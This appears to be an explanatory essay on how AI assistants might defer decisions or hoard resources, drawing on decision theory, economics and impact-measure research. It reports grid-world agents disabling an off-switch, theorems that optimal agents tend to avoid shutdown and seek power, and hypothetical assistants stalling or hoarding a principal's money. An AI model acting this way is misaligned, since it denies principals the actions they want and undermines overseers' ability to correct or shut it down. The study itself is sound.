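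It is natural for an assistant to plan only up to a cutoff date, but this can go wrong in the flat search. If the search must end in week 20, the best plan is to stop in week 20. But if the assistant looks twenty weeks ahead and makes a new plan every Monday, the cutoff keeps moving. In week 1 it plans to stop in week 21, in week 2 it plans to stop in week 22, and it never stops. Each plan has a definite end date, so Mara could read every one without noticing the problem.

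### Leaving it to a later self

An agent can wait forever even if waiting improves nothing. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe an agent that wants someone to press a button and doesn't care when. At each step, it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, it faces the same choice at the next step, running the same program.

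The agent reasons that if it doesn't press the button now, then at the next step it will either press it or have found an argument that the button will be pressed eventually even if it waits again. It concludes that the button will be pressed either way, so it doesn't need to press it now. It reasons the same way at every step, so it never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox, by analogy with a person who always means to do their work later.

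At each step, the agent relies on a later self to press the button, so it never presses it. If there were a known last step, the agent would press the button then, because it would have no later self to rely on.

Fallenstein and Soares build the argument into a formal design to show that it is more than wordplay. The agent has a default action, which here is to press the button. A second component suggests alternatives, and the agent accepts one only with a proof that it will do at least as well as the default, which seems very cautious. When the suggestion is to wait, however, the proof needs an extra assumption, that whatever the agent's later self proves is true.

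An agent can't safely assume that everything a later self proves is true if that later self uses the same system of proof. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. By Löb's theorem, if such a system can prove that a statement is true whenever the statement is provable in the system, then the system can already prove the statement. An agent that trusts its own proofs without limit can therefore prove anything, including that it is fine to wait.

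Giving each later self a different system doesn't remove the difficulty. Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Procrastination Paradox*, reports a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong about an endless series of systems, each of which proves that the next one is sound. Such systems can be consistent, but anything that satisfies their axioms must contain extra "numbers" that come after all the ordinary whole numbers. An agent could therefore prove that the button gets pressed at some numbered step, even though that step never arrives.

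The simplest fix is for the agent to stop assuming that its later proofs will be true. An agent that uses standard set theory without this assumption can't prove that waiting is acceptable, so it falls back on the default and presses the button. But it also can't approve even an obviously safe change to its own program, because it can't show that the changed version will reason soundly. Fallenstein and Soares call this the Löbian obstacle, and they want a solution that avoids both this obstacle and the endless waiting.

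A second repair is to rank the proof systems and let each trust only those below it. An agent at level 7 can hand over to one at level 6, and so on down to level 0, which trusts no other system. The agent could then put off pressing the button at most seven times, but it could also justify changing its own program only seven times, which Fallenstein and Soares find unsatisfactory.

Fallenstein and Soares think it more promising for the agent to trust its later self only about claims that would fail at some definite step if they were false, such as the claim that the AI never destroys the world. "The agent will eventually press the button" is not a claim of this kind, since no number of steps without a press can refute it. An agent can trust claims of the permitted kind through an endless series of later selves without running out of levels. If the agent discounts future benefits, comparisons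 of benefits also become claims of this kind, because the benefits beyond a distant enough step add up to very little. Discounting also makes the agent prefer to press the button now rather than later. Fallenstein and Soares describe these results as partial and leave the general problem open.

The paradox may also affect assistants that never prove theorems. Fallenstein and Soares expect similar problems without formal proofs, and they report that a system by Christiano and colleagues, which uses probabilities instead, has the paradox in almost the same form. In the later *Understanding Trust*, Demski treats an agent over time as a collection of separate decision-makers, one for each moment, and asks which of their properties each would want the next to keep. Trust between them is desirable, since an assistant could hardly carry out a long project if it expected its later self to abandon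 the work. But the paradox shows that an agent can stably trust its later selves and still get nothing done.

Mara's assistant could fall into a loose version of the trap if it reviews her affairs once a month and leaves notes for the next review. In March it sees that it hasn't enrolled her in the course, writes a note to deal with it in April, and considers the matter handled. In April it takes the note to mean that someone is dealing with the course, and copies it forward. The assistant could break this pattern if it had even a little doubt that the next review would happen. If it thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the April review won't take place, leaving the enrolment until then gives it at most a 99 percent chance of happening. Enrolling her now is better, as long as waiting brings no other advantage.

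### Plans that change when the moment comes

An agent may plan to act on a reasonable date and then put the action off when that date arrives. In 1991 the economist George Akerlof described how he had to post a box from India to his colleague Joseph Stiglitz, and for more than eight months decided each morning to send it the next day. He knew that waiting had a downside, but the effort of posting the box always seemed larger on the day itself.

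O'Donoghue and Rabin modelled this in 1999, and *Naive QH Discounting* (2024), a set of lecture slides, explains their approach. The slides compare three people. A time-consistent person makes the same trade-off between two dates however near they are. The other two give extra weight to the present. The naive one believes she will be free of this bias from tomorrow, while the sophisticated one predicts her future choices correctly. Procrastinating here means waiting when a time-consistent person would act.

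Suppose Mara has to fill in a long application for the course within twelve weeks. The work is as unpleasant to her as losing $100, and each week of delay costs her $10 in lost benefits. If she has no bias, she compares $100 now with $110 next week and fills in the form in week 1.

Now suppose she counts future costs at only 80 percent. Filling in the form this week still feels like $100, but leaving it until next week feels like 80 percent of $110, or $88, so she waits. If she is naive, she sincerely plans to do it next week, because leaving it until the week after would feel like $96. But next week she makes the same comparison and waits again. She fills in the form in week 12, when she has no choice, and the eleven weeks of delay have cost her $110. Without the deadline, she would never do it.

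If Mara is sophisticated, she works backwards from week 12. In week 11 she would leave the form until week 12, because a one-week delay would feel like $88, which is less than the $100 cost of doing it at once. In week 10 she would also wait until week 12, because a two-week delay would feel like $96. But in week 9 a three-week delay would feel like 80 percent of $130, or $104, so she would do the form at once. By the same reasoning, she would act in week 6 if she had not yet done so, and in week 3 before that. In week 1, she therefore knows that she will act in week 3, and she accepts the two-week delay. Her bias costs her $20 instead of $110, even though it is as strong as the naive Mara's.

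Partial self-knowledge may not help at all. Suppose she believes that from next week she will count the future at 90 percent, but she will actually keep counting it at 80. She thinks her later self would accept a one-week delay ($99) but not a two-week one ($108), so she expects to act within two weeks. A two-week delay still seems tolerable, so she waits, and she makes the same mistake every week until the deadline.

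The bias can also make people act too soon, when the reward is immediate and the drawback comes later. Someone who would do best to keep a bottle of ordinary wine for ten years may open it after two.

An assistant doesn't dislike forms, so the most likely source of this pattern is its principal. If it asks Mara every Monday whether to put the application in front of her that day, and obeys when she answers "next week", it will reproduce her procrastination exactly. Each answer truthfully reports what she wants at that moment. But because the assistant asks only about the current week, it never learns that every Monday she also wanted to have finished the form by the following Monday.

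### An assistant that forgets only the cost of waiting

Suppose Mara's assistant reasons soundly, has consistent preferences and estimates prices and volatility well, but enters zero for what she loses by not having the workshop. The mistake is easy to make because her bank statement shows the interest on the $50,000 but not the months she could have spent at a workbench.

Free waiting would be a problem for this assistant even if it were more skilled, because a better forecast of the share's value only improves the inputs to a formula that has no finite answer. Ordinary discounting doesn't help either. If the share must return 4 percent a year and the assistant counts none of that return as benefits to the owner, it will expect the full 4 percent as growth, which exactly cancels the discounting. The assistant might notice after some years that the share hadn't grown as expected, but Mara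 would already have lost those years.

The assistant is less likely to wait forever when searching for a flat. It would do so if it gave no weight at all to Mara's time. But if it left out only the rent she was paying elsewhere and still discounted by 1 percent a week, it would stop in week 9 or 10. The improvements shrink from week to week, so even a modest discount eventually outweighs them.

Leaving out what is lost by waiting also makes the assistant resemble the agent with the button, for which every date is equally good. This doesn't lead to the paradox by itself, because a competent assistant would avoid the false step in the argument by recognizing that the same program in the same situation will make the same choice next month. But it would have no reason to prefer this month to one thirty years from now if it was certain it could still act then. It would plan to act on a date that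 might be of no use to Mara.

Inconsistent preferences are a separate problem. The naive Mara counted the $10 in every comparison, and she would have filled in the form in week 1 only if each week of delay had cost her at least $25.

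## Reserves and hoards

An assistant that puts off a decision must keep the principal's resources in some form, and it will usually choose money. Suppose Mara's assistant has a last chance to enroll her in a $10,000 furniture-making course. The course would be worth $16,000 to her if she went on to work in the trade and nothing if she didn't. The assistant should pay only if it thinks she is more than 62.5 percent likely to work in the trade. Otherwise it should keep the $10,000, which she can later spend on whatever she turns out to want. A deposit on a flat or a van for a business would suit only a few of her possible futures, while money suits nearly all of them. An assistant can therefore have a good reason to save each time and build up a large balance without ever planning to. If it also scores her situation by how many options she has, it has a further reason to save.

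But holding money has drawbacks, because money can buy only what is still available. If Mara waits until she is 44, no amount of money will buy back the ten years or an offer that has expired, and she will have ten fewer years to practise any trade she learns then.

### How much to keep

In theory, the right size for a reserve follows from comparing the benefit of one more dollar with its cost. Opler, Pinkowitz and colleagues (1999), in *The determinants and implications of corporate cash holdings*, apply this to firms, which should add to their cash until the two are equal. For Mara, the rule is to hold another dollar as long as

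chance of needing it × cost of lacking it > cost of holding it

Suppose each dollar she lacks when she needs it costs her an extra 20 cents, because she has to borrow at a high rate or sell something in a hurry. Each dollar she keeps on hand costs her 4 cents a year, the difference between what it would earn elsewhere and what it earns in the account. She should then keep a dollar only if she is more than 20 percent likely to need it, because a 20 percent chance of saving 20 cents is worth 4 cents. If her unplanned needs over the year could be any amount from zero to $50,000, all equally likely, she should keep $40,000, since the chance that she will need more than that is 20 percent.

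The yearly cost of keeping other amounts shows how much a mistake matters:

| Amount kept | Holding cost | Expected cost of shortages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | $0 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| $40,000 | $1,600 | $200 | $1,800 |
| $50,000 | $2,000 | $0 | $2,000 |
| $125,000 | $5,000 | $0 | $5,000 |
| $200,000 | $8,000 | $0 | $8,000 |

Keeping $10,000 too much costs Mara only $200 a year, so the assistant can reasonably be a little cautious. But if it keeps more than $125,000 for emergencies, she is worse off than if it kept nothing for them.

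If the holding cost is zero, any dollar that has some chance of being useful is worth keeping, so Mara should keep $50,000, the most she could need in this example. Real needs rarely have a clear limit. Suppose instead that her needs average $25,000 but can be of any size, and that the chance of exceeding a given amount halves with every further $17,300. The reserve is still about $40,000 at a holding cost of 4 percent, but it rises to about $75,000 at 1 percent and $132,000 at 0.1 percent. At zero, no reserve is large enough for an assistant that can always imagine a larger emergency.

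The rule covers only unplanned needs. If the assistant also keeps $50,000 to buy the workshop share when a definite trigger occurs, that money has a stated use. It and the reserve total $90,000, so the assistant must still find a purpose for the other $110,000 or release it.

The cost of a shortage depends on how else Mara could raise the money. If an overdraft would reduce that cost from 20 cents per dollar to 5, she should keep a dollar only if she is more than 80 percent likely to need it, and her reserve falls to $10,000. The assistant could free $30,000 by arranging credit. However, Opler and his co-authors warn that lenders may cancel a firm's credit line when it most needs the money. They also expect a large shortage to cost more per dollar than a small one, which is a reason to keep somewhat more than the simple rule suggests.

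Opler and colleagues argue that if holding cash costs anything, a firm that simply lets it accumulate will eventually have too much. They are replying to some economists' argument that no particular amount of cash is right for a firm, because cash is just negative debt and a firm that borrows a dollar and keeps it is no better or worse off. That is true if borrowing and holding cash are both free.

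### Prudence and impatience

The theory of household saving explains why a shortage is harmful in terms of what an extra dollar of spending is worth to a person. Suppose this value is inversely proportional to Mara's yearly spending, so it doubles when she spends half as much. She earns $40,000 this year and will earn either $20,000 or $60,000 next year, with equal probability. If she saves nothing, an extra dollar next year will be worth twice as much to her as one this year should her income fall, and two-thirds as much should it rise, which averages to a third more. If we ignore interest and discounting, she should save about $4,500 this year, even though her expected income next year is the same.

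The economist Miles Kimball calls this tendency prudence, defined mathematically as a positive third derivative of a person's utility function. A person can dislike risk without being prudent. If the value of an extra dollar fell in a straight line as Mara spent more, the effects of good and bad outcomes on that value would cancel out, so she would dislike the risk but save nothing extra because of it.

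Precaution also matters less to a richer person. If Mara had $200,000 to spend over the same two years, on top of her income, the risk would lead her to carry over only about $1,400 more than she otherwise would.

Carroll (1992) uses prudence and impatience to explain what he calls buffer-stock saving, in which people save up to a target level of wealth and then stop. He counts people as impatient if they would borrow against future income to spend more today if that income were certain. Impatience makes them want to spend their savings, but prudence makes them reluctant to spend too much of them. Prudence is stronger when their wealth is below the target, so they save, and impatience is stronger when it is above the target, so they spend.

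How impatient a person must be to have such a target depends on more than the discount factor. Carroll and Shanker (2025), in *Theoretical Foundations of Buffer Stock Saving*, start from the rate at which someone's spending would grow if there were no uncertainty:

patience factor = (R × D)^(1/γ)

R is one plus the interest rate and D is the discount factor. The exponent contains γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra spending loses its value. A patience factor of 0.99 means the person would let their spending shrink by 1 percent a year.

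Their model measures a person's resources as a multiple of their normal income, which grows by a factor G each year and is also subject to permanent shocks. A shock multiplies normal income by a random number ψ (psi) that averages 1. The condition for a target, which they call strong growth impatience, is

(patience factor / G) × average of 1/ψ < 1

Two further conditions ensure that the person's plan makes sense at all, and both hold in every case below. With interest at 4 percent and γ equal to 2, Mara's result varies as follows:

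| Discount factor | Income growth | Permanent shocks | Left side of the condition | Condition met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | none | none | 0.994 | yes |
| 0.97 | none | none | 1.004 | no |
| 0.97 | 1% a year | none | 0.994 | yes |
| 0.97 | 1% a year | up or down 10% | 1.004 | no |
| 1.00 | 1% a year | none | 1.010 | no |

Growing income can therefore give a fairly patient person a target, because it keeps her wealth from growing faster than her income. Large permanent shocks can remove the target again, because they make her income fall more often, and each fall raises the ratio of wealth to income. Carroll and Shanker say that the added risk does not have this effect by making her save more, since precaution hardly matters to someone who is already very rich compared with her income. An assistant that measures Mara's reserve in months of income should check whether a rise in that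 number came from more money or from a lower salary.

The last row is the most relevant to assistants. An assistant can learn about Mara's risks from her payslips and bills, but not how much she wants to enjoy her money now. If it copies her prudence and doesn't discount, her income would have to grow by about 2 percent a year for her to have a target.

Survey evidence suggests that precaution alone doesn't justify a large balance for someone of Mara's age. In *Disentangling the Importance of the Precautionary Saving Motive*, Kennickell and Lusardi used a question from the 1995 and 1998 US Survey of Consumer Finances that asked people how much they wanted to have for precaution. They found the motive in virtually every type of household, but it did not lead to large amounts of wealth among young and middle-aged ones. These answers are a useful check on an assistant that would keep $200,000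 for emergencies, although what people say they want isn't necessarily what they should have.

### When wealth grows without limit

Chamberlain and Wilson (2000), in *Optimal Intertemporal Consumption under Uncertainty*, asked what happens in the very long run to a person who saves optimally. Their consumer lives forever, discounts the future and faces a limit on borrowing. The satisfaction she gets from spending in any one period also has an upper limit. With a constant interest rate, the result depends on R × D, the same product that appears in the patience factor:

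- If R × D is greater than 1, her spending eventually grows beyond any limit, with probability one, as long as she has some income.
- If R × D equals 1 and her income is certain, her spending never falls, and it generally settles at a finite level.
- If R × D equals 1 and her income is uncertain enough, her spending again grows beyond any limit, with probability one.

At 4 percent interest, R × D equals 1 when the discount factor is about 0.962. If the consumer's income has an upper limit and she can't borrow, her wealth must also grow without limit, because she can't spend more than she has.

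Her income is "uncertain enough" if she can never become nearly sure of the discounted value of her future income. Formally, there must be a fixed number ε (epsilon), greater than zero, such that at every date, and whatever has happened so far, the chance that this value lies in any given range of width ε is less than 1 − ε. If her income has an upper limit, it is enough that the variance of this value always stays above some fixed positive number. An income that depends on a new coin toss every year meets this condition, but one that becomes certain after ten years does not.

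The proof for R × D equal to 1 tracks how much an extra dollar of wealth is worth to the consumer. If she expected this value to rise, she would save more today, so under the best plan it never rises on average. A quantity that never rises on average and can't fall below zero must eventually approach a fixed level. If that level were above zero, her spending would become almost constant. Random income would then sooner or later leave her either with debts she couldn't pay, which she can't have, or with ever-growing savings, which would give her a reason to spend more. The value of an extra dollar must therefore approach zero, which happens only if her spending grows without limit.

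Chamberlain and Wilson admit that this proof doesn't give a very convincing economic explanation. They also reject the easy explanation that people who dislike risk save more when their income is uncertain. In one of their examples, a consumer with a limited lifetime dislikes risk but isn't prudent, and she spends her income each period, however uncertain the future is.

Impatience doesn't always prevent unlimited growth either. Chamberlain and Wilson cite an example by Schechtman and Escudero in which spending grows without limit even though R × D is less than 1. They also cite a condition on the utility function that rules this out.

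This result resembles free waiting, but the discounting is cancelled by interest on savings instead of growth in the workshop share. Free waiting can also happen without uncertainty, whereas savings at the boundary grow without limit only if income is uncertain. The outcomes are very different too. Mara gets nothing from a share she never buys, but Chamberlain and Wilson's consumer spends more and more as she grows richer, so unlimited wealth is not necessarily a hoard.

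A case that Schechtman studied in 1976 is much closer to a hoard. The consumer earns no interest, doesn't discount the future and can't borrow. In the long run, her spending settles at her average income while her savings grow without limit. She uses the savings only to keep her spending steady, but no finite amount can do this forever. Suppose Mara always spends her average income, and each year she earns either $10,000 more or $10,000 less than that, with equal probability. The typical gap between her total earnings and total spending will be about $100,000 after 100 years and $200,000 after 400. Her assistant could point to a real risk for every dollar it added to her savings, but if it plans as though she will live for 400 years, it is saving for shortfalls that would come after her death.

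The same thing can happen to a firm. Grullon, Kakhbod and colleagues (2022) model a firm that keeps cash to avoid the expense of raising money from investors in *Real Options and Financial Flexibility*. They note that if holding cash cost nothing, the firm would keep as much as it could and postpone its dividends indefinitely. Its shares would still have value because shareholders could take the cash out whenever they chose. Mara's balance has value for the same reason, but she benefits only if she eventually uses it.

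### What firms do with their cash

Companies provide the best evidence on reserves and hoards, because they publish their balances every year and their managers hold the money for someone else. Opler and his co-authors studied publicly traded American firms from 1971 to 1994. As the reserve rule predicts, firms with riskier cash flows and better growth opportunities held more cash relative to their other assets, while large firms and those with good credit ratings, which can raise money more easily, held less.

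But some firms held far more than the rule could explain. Managers may want more cash than their shareholders would choose, because it makes the firm safer and gives managers more freedom. They can therefore give too much weight to precaution while believing they are being careful. The economist Michael Jensen argued in 1986 that managers are reluctant to pay out spare cash, and his theory predicts they will spend it on new investments instead. Chrysler's shareholders got some protection against this in 1996, when the company's chairman agreed with the investor Kirk Kerkorian to return any liquid assets above $7.5 billion to shareholders.

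Jensen's prediction about spending has mixed support. Opler and his co-authors found that firms with excess cash had built it up from their own earnings, but spent only slightly more than other firms on new projects and acquisitions. Most firms that lost a large part of their excess cash had used it to cover operating losses. By contrast, a study by Jarrad Harford that they cite found that cash-rich firms were more likely to buy other companies, often in unrelated businesses, and that these purchases tended to reduce shareholders' wealth.

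It is hard to tell whether the money these firms spent covering losses had been a hoard. Covering losses is one of the purposes of a reserve, so the firms may have been right to hold cash that the model classed as excess. But a large balance can also let a failing business continue longer than it should. Opler and colleagues leave open whether the shareholders gained or lost. It could be just as hard to tell from an assistant's records, because money that it eventually spent on an emergency may still have been far more than Mara needed to keep.

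Corporate cash kept growing after their study ended. Among American firms that paid no dividends, the average ratio of cash to total assets more than doubled between 1980 and 2004, while the ratio showed no trend among firms that paid them. One explanation is that cash flows became riskier, which fits the precautionary motive.

Risk is less likely to explain all of the later rise in cash holdings. Pinkowitz, Stulz and Williamson, in *Multinationals and the High Cash Holdings Puzzle*, compared the cash American firms held after the financial crisis with what similar firms had held in the late 1990s. The excess averaged 1.86 percent of assets, but only multinationals had increased their excess during the 2000s. In the late 1990s, multinationals held about as much cash as comparable domestic firms, but after the crisis they held over 3 percent more of their assets in cash than those firms did.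 A general increase in risk should have led domestic firms to save more too.

Australian firms that held excess cash only temporarily earned significantly higher risk-adjusted returns than firms whose excess persisted. This fits the idea that investors penalise hoarding, though firms that quickly find a use for their money may also be better run in other ways.

### Waiting to have more cash

A shortage of money can be a reason to postpone an investment, even when waiting will bring no new information. In the model by Grullon and his co-authors, a firm can pay a fixed, unrecoverable sum at any time to become permanently more productive. It can use its own cash or raise money from investors at a cost. The researchers measure the value of delay by comparing this firm with an otherwise identical one that must invest now or never.

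They found that the value of delay first rises and then falls as the firm's cash increases. A firm with very little cash gains little from delay, because it would need a long time to save the price of the investment and would probably have to raise outside money anyway to stay in business. Delay is most valuable when the firm has about enough cash to pay for the investment, because paying immediately would leave it with almost nothing. A firm with much more cash can invest and still have a comfortable reserve, so saving more would barely help it.

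Nobody can observe the value of delay directly, so Grullon and colleagues used share prices to test whether the option to wait is most valuable for firms with a medium amount of cash. If so, these firms' share prices should respond most favourably when uncertainty rises, because uncertainty makes the option worth more. The researchers used 1.86 million monthly observations on 15,221 American firms from 1964 to 2020, and measured each firm's cash against its own average. When they sorted the observations into ten groups by cash, the response rose and then fell as cash increased. In a formal test, this pattern was not statistically significant for the full sample. It was significant only when firms were small by the standards of their own history.

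In a second test, firms were less likely to make a large investment when their share price became more volatile, and this effect was strongest among firms with a medium amount of cash. The result was statistically significant and fits the model, although neither test measures the value of waiting itself.

The worst time for Mara to pay $50,000 for the workshop share would be when she had exactly $50,000. The purchase would leave her with no reserve, and by the earlier figures she could expect shortages to cost her $5,000 a year. Waiting until she had $90,000 would let her buy the share and keep the full $40,000 reserve. If she had only $5,000, she would have to borrow or save for years, so a short wait would gain her little.

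Mara has $200,000, so she could buy the share and still have $150,000, nearly four times her reserve. Her assistant may have reasons to wait, such as the council's ruling, but her balance isn't one of them. If it kept saving until she had $220,000, she would be no safer when she bought the share, and the larger balance would cost her another $800 a year to hold.

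## How the way options are counted shapes behaviour

An assistant told to keep options open needs a way to measure how open they are. The simplest measure is the number of outcomes still reachable, and it leads to both indefinite deferral and resource hoarding. Suppose Mara has $2 at a market stall that sells an apple, a coffee, a newspaper and a bar of soap for $1 each, with one of each left. She can go home with nothing, any one of the goods or any of six pairs, so she can reach 11 final bundles. If her assistant buys the apple, she can reach only four: the apple alone, or the apple and one of the other three goods. After a second purchase, only one bundle remains. An assistant that keeps the number of reachable bundles as high as possible will never buy anything, however much Mara wants an apple.

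The same score makes more money attractive. With a third dollar, Mara could choose from 15 bundles, and with a fourth, from all 16. If the stall never ran out of anything, she could choose from 15 bundles with $2 and 1,001 with $10, and the count would keep rising with every further dollar.

An option measure is a rule, like this one, that scores a situation by how many or how good a person's available options are. The difference between such measures that matters most for deferral and hoarding is whether an option still counts once someone has used it. In the bundle count it doesn't, so the apple counts while Mara could still buy it but adds nothing once she is eating it.

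### Counts, menus and empowerment

The economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu showed in 1990 that a plain count follows from three conditions on how much freedom of choice a set of options offers:

- Any two sets with a single option each offer the same freedom.
- A set of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
- Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

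The only ranking that meets all three is by number of options, known as the cardinality rule. It ignores quality, because having only the apple available counts the same as having only the soap. It also ignores similarity, so a second, nearly identical apple adds as much as the coffee. Once Mara has made her final choice, she has one option left and the lowest possible score, whatever she chose. This is harmless when the score only describes how free she is at a given moment, but it causes trouble when an assistant tries to maximise it.

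In 1979, another economist, David Kreps, had valued options by what people eventually do with them. In his model, a person picks a menu now and one item from it later, when she knows her tastes. Under his conditions, a menu M is worth

sum over possible future tastes of (value of the best item in M for that taste)

Under this way of counting, a menu is worth only what the person will take from it, so an option still counts in full once it is used. Suppose Mara will find out tomorrow which two of four goods she wants. Each pair is equally likely, a good she wants is worth $3 to her, and the others are worth nothing. Her assistant has $2, and each good costs $1. If it waits, it can buy her goods worth $6. If it buys one at random today, it has an even chance of buying one she doesn't want, and the average falls to $4.50. It should therefore wait until tomorrow but no longer, because neither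 another day nor a third dollar would add to the $6.

Kreps's measure gives less protection if the assistant can always imagine another taste Mara might develop, because each one may justify a larger menu. His formula also contains no dates, so an assistant that uses it still has to subtract the loss from waiting.

Empowerment, an information-theoretic measure that Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed in 2005, is the channel capacity between a person's actions and the resulting states of the world. Channel capacity is the largest amount of information, in bits, that the resulting state could carry about which actions the person took. If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results. Empowerment counts only the outcomes a person controls, so if the stallholder hands over a random item whatever Mara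 orders, her empowerment is zero, even though she could go home with any of the four goods.

The three measures give these scores at the stall, if empowerment looks far enough ahead to include every purchase:

| Measure | $2, nothing bought | One good bought | Two goods bought | $3, nothing bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of reachable bundles | 11 | 4 | 1 | 15 |
| Empowerment | 3.46 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits | 3.91 bits |
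| Best eventual choice, once Mara knows what she wants and buys it | $6 | $6 | $6 | $6 |

An assistant that maximises empowerment will sometimes act. A $1 bus ticket to a market with fifty stalls would leave Mara with slightly fewer choices here but give her many more there, so the assistant would buy it. It would then refuse to buy anything at the larger market. More generally, it would pay for things that lead to further choices, such as a driving licence, but not for things Mara would only enjoy, such as dinner.

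Looking only a few steps ahead reduces the incentive to hoard. If Mara can make only one purchase within the period the measure covers, a second dollar adds nothing to her empowerment. But the assistant still won't spend her last dollar, because that would leave her with one possible outcome instead of several.

These scores also rely on the unstated assumption that Mara's assistant will buy what she asks for. If it never buys anything, and she can shop only through it, she can reach only the empty bundle instead of 11 bundles, so the assistant has protected choices that its own behaviour prevents her from making.

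### Penalising gains as well as losses

An assistant can also treat options as a constraint on its work instead of the purpose of it. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give an agent an ordinary task, plus a set of auxiliary goals that it isn't supposed to pursue. The agent loses reward whenever an action changes how well it could pursue them. They call this attainable utility preservation. For each auxiliary goal i, let Qᵢ(a) be how well the agent could do at that goal if it took action a now and then pursued the goal as well as possible. The agent's reward for action a becomes

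task reward − λ × [sum of |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(nothing)|] / [sum of Qᵢ(nothing)]

The number λ (lambda) sets how cautious the agent is. The vertical bars mean that gains in ability reduce the reward as much as losses do.

Suppose the auxiliary goals at the stall are the 16 possible combinations of goods, with no discounting. If the assistant does nothing, 11 of them remain reachable. Buying the apple makes seven of those unreachable, so the penalty is 7/11 of λ. Accepting a third dollar would make four more reachable, so the penalty would be 4/11 of λ. With λ at 0.67, the default in the experiments, the penalties are about 0.43 and 0.24. If carrying out Mara's order is worth 1 to the assistant, it will buy the apple, but it will turn down the extra dollar unless the dollar helps with its task.

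Turner and colleagues penalise gains in what an agent can do, as well as losses, because its designers must be able to correct its task. A more capable agent could serve them better after the correction, but it could also prevent them from making it. If an agent will be shut down when it does nothing, disabling the off-switch increases what it can do compared with inaction, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. In their tests in a small grid world, versions that penalised only losses disabled the switch. The full version, which planned several steps ahead, did not. A simpler version, which looked only one step ahead, disabled it despite the penalty on gains, because one step of extra running time looked like a small change.

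The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble what the designers want. The experiments used randomly generated goals, and as few as five were enough to prevent side effects in one of the grid worlds.

Doing nothing never incurs a penalty, so only the task reward gives the agent a reason to act. In these experiments, reaching the goal earned 1 point but ended the episode, which left the agent unable to pursue any auxiliary goal and incurred a penalty of λ. Finishing was therefore worth 1 − λ. With λ at 0.67, the agent gained 0.33 by finishing, but with λ above 1 it never finished. A designer could thus cause indefinite deferral by setting λ too high.

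Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does useful work. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) argues that the original method offers no principled way to choose λ for a given safety target. The paper proposes adjusting λ while the system runs, using a statistical technique that limits the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

The penalty discourages an assistant from gathering resources but doesn't make it release what it already has. Leaving Mara's $200,000 in the account counts as doing nothing. So does letting the interest accumulate, because the balance would have grown without any action by the assistant.

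The choice of baseline also affects behaviour. In another test, an agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. Some versions of the agent compared the present with a world in which they had never acted. They rescued the vase, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, where it broke. An assistant with this baseline might buy Mara a train ticket and then cancel it to restore her bank balance. Turner and colleagues avoid this by comparing each action only with doing nothing at that moment.

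### Power as a means to other goals

An agent can also keep options open without having been told to, because options help with almost any goal. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define an agent's power in a state as how well it could do from there on average across many possible goals. A goal here is a reward function, which gives each state a number, and V* is the most discounted reward the agent could collect. With discount factor γ (gamma),

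POWER = (1 − γ)/γ × average of (V* − reward for the current state)

The formula leaves out the current state's reward because the agent can no longer affect it. The factor in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose the reward for each bundle at the stall is a random number between 0 and 1, and the agent is extremely patient. The best of k such numbers averages k/(k+1), so the agent's power is about 0.92 with 11 bundles within reach, 0.80 with four and 0.50 with one. Each extra option adds less than the one before, but buying still reduces the agent's power.

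Turner and colleagues prove two main results for agents that choose perfectly in worlds with a finite number of states. The first concerns two actions, A and B, where A leads to everything B leads to, apart from a relabelling of states, and perhaps to more. If the rewards in any reward function are swapped among the states in every possible way, A is better than B at least as often as the reverse. This holds for any discount factor, subject to some technical conditions.

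The second result covers agents that maximise their average reward over an endless future. They tend to end up in whichever part of the world offers more places to settle. Shutdown is a single state the agent can't leave, so avoiding it is best under most reward functions.

However, the same result implies that such agents usually spend their money. Holding $2 forever is one of 11 possible final outcomes at the stall. If each is equally likely to be the best, the agent will buy something in 10 cases out of 11. It values money for what it can eventually buy, whereas an assistant whose goal is the option measure itself never buys anything.

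Reversible actions also have little effect on a patient agent's power. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move between two states in a single step in either direction, its power in the two states differs by at most 1 − γ times the range of possible rewards. With γ at 0.99, this is 1 percent of the range. If Mara could return the apple for a full refund, even an assistant that maximised this measure would have little reason to refuse to buy it.

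The link between patience and hoarding is more speculative. Turner and colleagues conjecture that when the discount factor γ is close to 1, optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at everyone else's expense. They have proved the weaker result that an action that increases power at γ = 1 also increases it when γ is close enough to 1, but they leave open whether such actions are then usually optimal.

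A calculation makes the conjecture plausible. Suppose an agent can double its yearly benefits forever if it first spends ten years gathering resources and receiving no benefits. It should do so if 2γ¹⁰ is greater than 1, where γ is its yearly discount factor, so γ must be above about 0.933. If the gathering takes a hundred years, the threshold is about 0.993. A more patient agent will therefore gather for longer, although in this example it still uses what it has gathered.

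*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the proofs from perfect agents to a wide range of decision procedures that someone can redirect towards different outcomes by changing a setting. In his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner informally predicts that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. This prediction goes well beyond the theorems. The proofs give every rearrangement of a reward function equal weight, but designers don't choose rewards at random.

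### Counting the goals a person will reach

Heitzig and Potham measure a person's power by the goals she would actually reach, given how their robot behaves. Their basic quantity is goal-attainment capability, C. It is 1 if she has reached a goal. If she hasn't, and the situation can still change, it is

C now = γₕ × expected C at the next step

where γₕ is the person's discount factor. C is therefore the probability that she will reach the goal, reduced for delay. A goal that remains possible forever but that she never reaches has a C of zero. If Mara's assistant never buys anything, every bundle except the empty one scores zero, so the measure exposes the assumption hidden in the plain count.

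A person's individual power combines her capabilities across all her possible goals:

individual power = log₂ (sum of C^ζ over all goals)

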